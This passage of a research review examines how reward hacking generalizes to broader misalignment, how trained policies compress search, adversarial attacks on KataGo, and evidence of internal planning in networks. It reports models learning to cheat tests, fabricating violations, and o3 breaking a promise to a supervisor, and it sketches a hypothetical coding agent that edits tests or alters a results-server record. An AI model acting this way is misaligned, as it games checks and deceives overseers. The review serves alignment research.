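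Jose and Stastny provide the cleanest comparison. They trained Llama on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was the only way to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. They then changed only the wording of the training prompt, telling the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. This technique, called inoculation prompting, had also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but Golechha and colleagues got less clear results.

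If the wording matters this much, the reward for hacking cannot by itself explain the broader misbehaviour. An aim for high coding scores doesn't explain it either, because framing a colleague doesn't make any test pass. A better explanation may be that hacking against instructions makes the model behave more like the dishonest characters it has read about. Jose and Stastny have some evidence for this kind of association. They trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it based more of its answers to ethical questions on consequences. Learning to hack had no meaningful effect of this kind on a model that hadn't trained on the documents.

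Jose and Stastny ran this experiment after they had tried and failed to prevent misalignment by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model began to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. This suggests that asking a model what it has learned can be misleading.

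Yudelson and Ivanov's near-zero result remains hard to explain. Both of their models can become misaligned, since they did so after fine-tuning on insecure code. The environments may have been too varied for the models to form a single association with hacking, or the models may have needed a description of hacking as a distinct kind of behaviour before training. The other groups supplied such a description, which fits the second explanation. A commenter on their post wrote that several earlier attempts to get this effect had failed and gone unpublished. If so, published results make the effect look more reliable than it is.

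The trading test comes closest to showing a general aim, since the fabricated violation would increase the AI's own influence. But the scenario shows the model both the opportunity and the benefit, so a model playing a villain might fabricate the violation without having any lasting goal.

### Telling a habit from an aim

A habit and an aim predict different behaviour when the way to get a reward changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, turned this into an experiment. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style f, such as a compact way of building lists, while users or developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If q is the share of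 answers in style f, G stands for the grader and O for the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=q(G_f,\,O_{\neg f})-q(G_{\neg f},\,O_f)$$

A fixed habit of writing in one style affects both copies equally, so the gap stays near zero. A model that tries to please its grader will switch styles, which makes the gap large. The opposing preference is needed because a model that only knew the grader's taste might assume its users shared it.

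The researchers applied the measure to two reward hackers from Redwood Research, built on the same base models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points before the hacking training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. List-building style isn't a hack, so a learned set of hacks does not explain the change. The GPT-OSS hacker seems to have learned a more general tendency to follow its grader, at least in short Python tasks.

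They also tested two stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In each test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. This time, the documents taught the model that the grader rewards either task completion or honesty. At the later stage, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the model simply had a habit of breaking promises, its behavior would not change so much with its beliefs about the grader.

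This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something more flexible than a habit, but it is limited. The documents described situations much like the test, and with the neutral coding styles the increase over training was smaller and less certain in some environments. The gap also doesn't show why the model wants approval. It could value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the view that late-stage o3 was just seeking reward on its current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

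Mallen and Shlegeris suggest another approach, honest tests, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if this leads the developers to retrain it, whereas an agent that wants to be deployed would have a reason to refuse so that its motives stay hidden. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore expects idealized reward-seekers to be noticeable at first, but warns that similar motives carry different risks.

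*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model's aim to please the grader might not generalize to deployment situations with no clear grader. A model could also learn separately what each kind of grader checks for, and then behave well only in situations that resemble those where the relevant grader was used.

For the coding agent, a direct test would offer two actions on an unfamiliar server. One resembles Exploit A but no longer produces a pass, such as editing a test file that the server ignores. The other looks like nothing in training but does produce a pass, such as changing the stored record. An agent acting from habit would favour editing the test file, while one aiming for a recorded pass would favour changing the record. The agent would have to know what each action does. Otherwise, it might leave the record alone simply because it didn't know that changing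 it would work. Yudelson and Ivanov ran into this problem in a maze environment. The few times their model found the file containing the reward function, it successfully gamed the function, but usually it never looked.

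## How does a trained policy compress search into quick responses?

A policy can answer without searching if training has fitted it to the solutions of many similar problems. It then answers quickly, and its answers are often nearly as good as those a search would find. But it picks up the mistakes in those solutions, and its answers to unfamiliar problems depend on how well it generalizes.

### Solving a problem or recalling solutions

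Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, took the distinction between direct and amortized optimization from statistics and applied it to AI safety. A direct optimizer works out an answer for each new situation, like the planner described earlier. Writing F(s, a) for the planner's score U(P(s, a)), its choice is

$$a^{*}(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}F(s,a)$$

An amortized optimizer starts from a collection of solved situations, (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N), and fits a function to them:

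$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(a_i,\pi_\theta(s_i)\big)$$

Here L measures how far the policy's answer is from the known solution. In a new situation, the system just evaluates the fitted policy. It doesn't compare actions, and it no longer needs F. (Millidge's own formulas use one symbol for both answers and parameters, so these follow a cleaner version that a reader suggested in reply.)

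Amortization spreads the large amount of computation used in training over many later answers, each of which takes little computation to produce. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives an example from a model of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

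Amos also describes training without solved examples, by adjusting the parameters until the policy's own answers score well on average. Most reinforcement learning works roughly this way, so Millidge counts it as amortized too.

### The amortization gap

A fitted policy usually does somewhat worse than a fresh search would. The loss is called the amortization gap. For a single situation it is

$$\text{gap}(s)=F\big(s,a^{*}(s)\big)-F\big(s,\pi_{\hat\theta}(s)\big)$$

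The gap can't be negative if a*(s) is the best available action. Real searches often miss the best action, so a good policy can sometimes beat them.

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured such gaps in models of images. The gap was a bigger problem on harder datasets, and a larger network reduced it. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) studied policies for simulated robots. The gap had only a minor effect on the policies' final performance but made them explore less well during training. The paper also notes that an ordinary policy network can't adapt to a new objective, because it gets feedback only after it has answered.

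The gap is measured in score, so closing it helps only to the extent that the score is accurate. Marino and colleagues built a policy that refines each action in several steps, using a learned estimate of future reward. The policy found higher-scoring actions than an ordinary policy network, but it also exploited errors in the estimate more. They had to penalize uncertain estimates more heavily to keep training stable.

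### Expert iteration in AlphaGo Zero

The solved examples have to come from somewhere. In expert iteration, they come from a search that the policy itself guides. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls the search the expert and the network its apprentice. In the same year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used this kind of loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from its rules alone. The loop works as follows:

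1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.
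3. The search converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities, m. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does. The program draws its move from them.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z.
5. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-m^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term corrects the estimate of the winner, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The next games use the new network. Its better suggestions and evaluations make the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* points out that the strength of the search limits how far the apprentice network can improve in each round.

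After 40 days and 29 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network reached 3,055 by playing the move it gave the highest probability. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, but below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Training had therefore compressed a lot of search into the network, but searching during play still added 2,130 points.

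Go has an unusual advantage because its rules give the true result of every finished game. The first term of the loss tends to correct v's errors about positions that occur in the program's own games, but it does not correct errors about positions that never occur.

### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much computation during play could be replaced by computation in training. The experiments used Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and varied how much they searched when playing. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in computation during play at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

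Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation for the result is that a search optimizes for only one position, whereas training has to optimize for the whole range of positions. Whether extra computation is better used in training or during play therefore depends on how often the system will be used. The rate at which one can replace the other was measured on small boards, where the best agents already play almost perfectly, and may differ elsewhere.

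In chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to compress an existing engine. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, and then had it play the move with the highest prediction. In a tournament between programs without search, it did about as well as the move network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, but clearly worse than Leela's value network. The same tournament included programs that search:

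| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (move network), 1,992 (value network) | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (move network), 2,418 (value network) | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | none used |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the examples | none used | 2,711 |

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But the network was rated 412 points below its teacher in the tournament, and the researchers don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

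The policy still does some optimization at runtime. It compares the predicted values of all legal moves, typically about 30, but never looks at the opponent's replies. A smaller network trained to name the best move directly solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that predicted the value of each move. Most of this difference probably arose because the second network was trained on many more examples.

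Searchless networks have continued to improve. Ruoss and colleagues report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, outperform their own networks of similar size and need less computation. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a later Leela network playing without search won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela with search at 3,444 in April 2026, on a rating scale that isn't comparable with the figures above.

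### Inheriting a scorer's mistakes

If the scorer behind a search is flawed, a policy that imitates the search learns the flaw's consequences along with everything else. Suppose a planner chooses actions for the coding agent, and its scorer rates each action by the chance that it leads to a recorded pass:

| Situation | Repair the code | Edit the tests | Alter the record | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
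| Training: easy bug, protected tests | 0.9 | 0 | not possible | Repair |
| Training: hard bug, editable tests | 0.3 | 1 | not possible | Edit the tests (Exploit A) |
| Deployment: hard bug, protected tests, editable record | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Alter the record (Exploit B) |

The developers train a policy to imitate the search in the two training situations. When it is next given a hard bug with editable tests, the policy edits the tests immediately, without planning. The amortization gap is zero, and the policy has learned Exploit A in full from the search.

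None of the policy's training examples involve altering a record. In the deployment situation, it might try a repair, as it learned to do when tests are protected. This is a poor choice by the scorer's standards, with a gap of 0.7, but the repair produces working software 30% of the time and altering the record never does, so here the developers benefit from the gap. The policy could still arrive at Exploit B by generalizing from Exploit A. Otherwise, someone would have to run a new search in the deployment situation to find it. If the developers run that search and add its answer to the training examples, the next policy will alter records without searching.

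A reply to Millidge's post makes the same point more generally. If the search finds unwanted solutions, they end up in the dataset and the amortized agent learns them. Removing them from the data could be as hard as keeping the search from finding them.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a winning chance, so they recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. As a result, the network did not learn to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. In completely won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans, and occasionally it drew or even lost. They fixed this by using Stockfish to select the move when the five best moves all appeared at least 99% certain to win.

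### Does a policy stay close to its past behaviour?

Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers carry different risks. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things entirely unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how its network generalizes, so its behaviour in new situations is likely to "concentrate around previous behaviour". Millidge also expects this behaviour to be predictable before deployment, because networks improve with size and data in a regular way.

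Chess offers a way to test this. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network like that of Ruoss and colleagues to predict Stockfish's best move. They excluded from its training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had excluded and on stranger ones.

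| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions of the removed kinds | about 97% | about 31% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network nearly always played legal chess moves, so its behaviour stayed recognizable throughout, which fits Millidge's claim. But the moves ranged from almost as good as usual to almost useless. White is so far ahead on the artificial boards that many other moves probably also win, so the 2% figure may understate how well the network played.

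The puzzles show that a policy can carry out a precise sequence of moves in a kind of position it has never seen, so a skilled exploit could also work in unfamiliar situations. But a long exploit becomes less likely to work as situations become stranger. The results also give little reason to think that behaviour can be predicted in advance. According to a reply to Millidge, regularities on familiar data probably don't reveal much about unfamiliar data, since nobody can list all the ways data can be unfamiliar.

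A policy can stay close to its past behaviour and still be unsafe, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin by doing exactly what it had always done.

### The attacks on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a trained Go network fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters, and training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

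In Go, players place stones and capture groups that they surround. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search more. A visit is one simulation of the search:

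| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on fast home computers. More search helped, but it did not come close to removing the weakness, probably because the search relies on the same network to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions where it stops. The search can correct the network's errors only if it happens to follow the right moves far enough to reach the capture.

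Search was a better defense against an earlier attack, which caused the network to pass too soon and lose on points. That attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. The adversary could still win 88% by simulating KataGo's search more accurately, which took much more computation.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more defences. A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that handled nearly all the earlier attacks, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against it at the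 same number of visits. Replacing the network with a different type didn't help either.

Defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. The network seems to have learned each variation separately, although people find the differences trivial. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. If so, this is the same limit of expert iteration, since neither the search nor the game results can correct the network's judgment of positions that never come up.

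These attacks are a case of adversarial Goodhart. Another player, rather than KataGo itself, steered the game to positions that KataGo misjudged, and KataGo lost while playing much as it always had. The results do not show how often such positions arise by accident. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Once it was known, a Go expert on their team learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

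### When the learned function is itself a search

According to several replies to Millidge, amortized training does not rule out direct optimization at runtime. People can build a planner around a trained network, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did. A network could also learn a search algorithm from data, according to a discussion of a 2023 summary, *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*.

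Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, combined a language model with search in two ways. They first trained the model on board games and ran an ordinary tree search on top of it. Together, the model and search reached grandmaster level in chess with roughly 100 to 1,000 simulations per move. They then wrote out search trees as text, up to three moves deep, and trained the model to produce them. Given a new position, the model writes down possible moves, the replies and their values, and then picks a move. It plays better with a larger search budget.

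This training is amortized optimization because it fits a function to solved examples. But the model learned to imitate the process of searching, and at runtime it compares options for a position that may be new. We therefore can't infer from the amortized training how the trained system makes its choices, or how far they can depart from its past behaviour.

Millidge allowed for this in a postscript and expected advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization. But he thought a powerful search would be hard to fit inside a single pass through a current network, because the number of steps is fixed. One reply called this overconfident, arguing that nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs.

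## Do trained networks search while they run?

Some trained networks search while they run. Researchers have traced a planning process inside a small network that plays a puzzle game, and current language models solve unfamiliar games by working through possibilities in text and code. There is much less evidence of search inside a single pass through a language model. None of these findings shows that a system's search serves one lasting objective.

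### Why training might produce a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this definition. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", because the model is one level below the training loop, which is also an optimizer. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

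One reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that training has to prepare a model for many different situations. Suppose there are N kinds, each of which needs a different policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. If the model itself does x bits of search in each situation, training has to spend f(x) bits on building that ability and can divide only the rest among the N kinds. The best amount of runtime search is then

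$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

If building in one more bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training, it is worthwhile once there are more than 1,000 kinds of situation. This toy model explains why varied environments should favour search.

Training that favours simple policies might also produce search, because a general procedure for finding paths is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. This could happen even if training only ever used one maze. Memory should also help, because a search can store intermediate results there. On the other hand, training that penalizes slow answers should favour amortized responses. A half-built search may also earn no reward, so a method that improves parameters in small steps might never reach a complete one.

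### The cost of search

A 2022 post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the compression argument. If computation were unlimited, a search with a simple goal would usually be the shortest program for a task. But a neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation, which in the post's example is at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Evaluating candidates uses computation that could otherwise improve a direct answer. According to the post, training doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage, so a loose collection of heuristics is more likely than search.

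The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes. It also allows that training could favour goal-directed control without search.

One reader asked why a network had to be either pure search or no search, since it could learn many heuristics that make its search more efficient. The post's author agreed that search comes in degrees, from depth-first search, which follows one line of options after another, to a thermostat, which compares no options. The author still expected training to produce something closer to the thermostat.

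Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. Wentworth defines it as a general problem-solving method that can take many different objectives and return something that scores well on each. Under this definition, evaluating candidates one by one is just one, inefficient way to search. People working on a hard problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. They are searching by Wentworth's definition but hardly at all by the post's.

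The broader definition seems more relevant to an exploit like altering the record on the results server (Exploit B). An agent could find such an exploit after considering only three options, if one of them was new.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network searches, so researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a future move, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change some of the activations and measure the effect on the output, which tests whether the network relies on what they changed.

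*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied both tools to a network from Leela Chess Zero, without its usual tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

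For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They expected large effects from the altered square and the first move's landing square. Excluding those two squares and the third move's landing square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

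They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

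These interventions show that the network's choice of move depends on information about a later move. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, and their puzzles were unusually likely to require look-ahead. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it processes several possible sequences of moves, although this varied a lot between positions.

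Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that a chess network "forgets", to see whether its look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors (habits from training) can override look-ahead.

### A planner inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban resembles the randomized mazes that the 2022 post treated as an exception. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and the layout changes from level to level. Since the player can't pull boxes, one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine the same type of agent, a small recurrent network that runs its activations through the same layers several times before each move. It learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

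In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next leave it and from which side the agent would next enter it. On a map of the level, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

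To test whether the agent used these routes, they built levels with a short path and a long one, then altered the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with 28% to 34% for alterations based on untrained probes. Making it push a box the long way was harder and worked in 56% to 81% of trials.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent's activations predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes a box, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. It seems to have learned to delay irreversible moves while it computes. However, the researchers tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't search in the sense of generating several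 plans and picking the one with the highest value, because they looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none.

In a later paper, members of the same group worked out much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that some of the network's channels work as maps of the plan. A high value on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. The process runs roughly as follows:

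1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend these routes one square at a time.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

When the researchers cut the connections behind the last step, both routes stayed active. When they kept 59 route-holding channels from carrying over information from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Strengthening the connections that extend routes helped the agent solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained on 10×10 boards.

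Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Whether this network meets the 2019 definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. The strength of a route works somewhat like a score, but it doesn't match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. Nothing in the channels measures a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they tend to connect to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. So the network's planning follows a slightly different standard from its training reward, although the difference is harmless here.

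### Planned words in language models

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the experiment. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It represented "rabbit" before writing the word, and changing this representation changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

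Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it so that they fit (backward planning). They tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

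Couplets gave weaker results. When the researchers strengthened a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models therefore planned forward but showed little backward planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can mislead. The study examined three model families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in 63% of samples at the most sensitive layer. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, because they drew the rhyme directly from the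 first line's final word when generating the rhyming word.

Choosing a rhyme a line ahead is planning, but these experiments don't show that a model compares several rhymes and picks the best. They also don't set an upper limit on how much models can plan, since planning increased with size and the open models tested are much smaller than today's strongest ones.

### More steps than one pass allows

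Even if Millidge is right that a powerful search won't easily fit into one pass through a network, a language model can spread the search over many passes. Each pass produces a token (a word or part of a word), which becomes input to the next pass. A model with 50 layers that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers can therefore chain up to 500,000 layer computations. The main restriction is that results from the last layer of one pass can reach the first layer of the next only through the tokens.

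Developers train reasoning models to write a long text before answering, and the models use this text as memory. They try a step, check it and sometimes go back. Bush and colleagues compare the way the Sokoban agent revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself.

This also weakens the 2022 argument, which assumed a fixed computation budget. A model that can write another thousand tokens can search without giving up a good direct answer. Training that penalizes long answers would partly restore that tradeoff.

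The coding agent, for example, could write down three possible repairs, work out how each would affect the tests and choose one. It could also make a change, run the tests, read the error message and undo the change.

The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though. A model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it, so an option it rejects in writing may have played no part in its choice. Researchers can test whether the text matters by removing it and seeing whether the model does worse.

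### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark that has provided such a check, partly by accident. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules, including what counts as winning. The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and they keep most of them private.

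Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human solves a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Only actions in the game are counted, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

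When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The test setup makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. OpenAI's own setup kept the reasoning and summarized long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares a standard setup, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning.

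| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures are for its highest effort setting, and a lower setting reached 99.9% when the model could keep its reasoning. Within each row, the model's parameters are the same, so the difference comes from what it can carry over from one move to the next. This is good evidence that these models work out solutions while they play. Some of the difference may be because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, which makes the standard setup unfamiliar to them.

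ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, while playing, kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. With its reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It therefore probably compared many of its options in its reasoning rather than by trying them in the game, which would make this a search in a map.

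In another setup, the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened in the game. The search here is ordinary, readable code, so it doesn't matter whether the network also searches internally.

High scores could partly reflect practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that practice on similar puzzles raised scores on the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the colour code of those puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. Newer models could have learned from similar practice how to explore a game and plan in it. That would be an amortized skill, but a model would still have to apply it to rules it had never seen.

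### Search without a lasting objective

The standard prompt for ARC-AGI-3 is an instruction to win. The model works out what winning means in each game and plans for that, so its ability to search is general but its objective comes from the task. By contrast, the Sokoban agent can plan only for getting boxes onto targets, because the same connections encode the goal and do the planning. A system can therefore search without a stable objective. It can also have a fixed target without searching, as a thermostat does. The 2019 paper assumes that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, though according to a footnote, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

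To find a lasting objective, researchers would need to identify a representation that ranks options across many different tasks, and then show that altering this representation changes the choices in all of them. None of the experiments above does this. The closest evidence from language models counts against a lasting objective, since Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen-3 models learned separate mechanisms for different planning tasks. But those models planned only a few words ahead, and the result may not hold for agents that work on a task for hours.

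The coding agent wouldn't need a lasting objective to use Exploit B. If the company asks it to get a failing build to pass, it might make a recorded pass its objective for that task, search for ways to get one, and alter the record. If its next task were to review code, it would have no reason to touch the server, but an agent with a lasting objective of getting passes recorded might use the review to secure its access to the server for later.

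## What happens when a planner optimizes a learned score at runtime?

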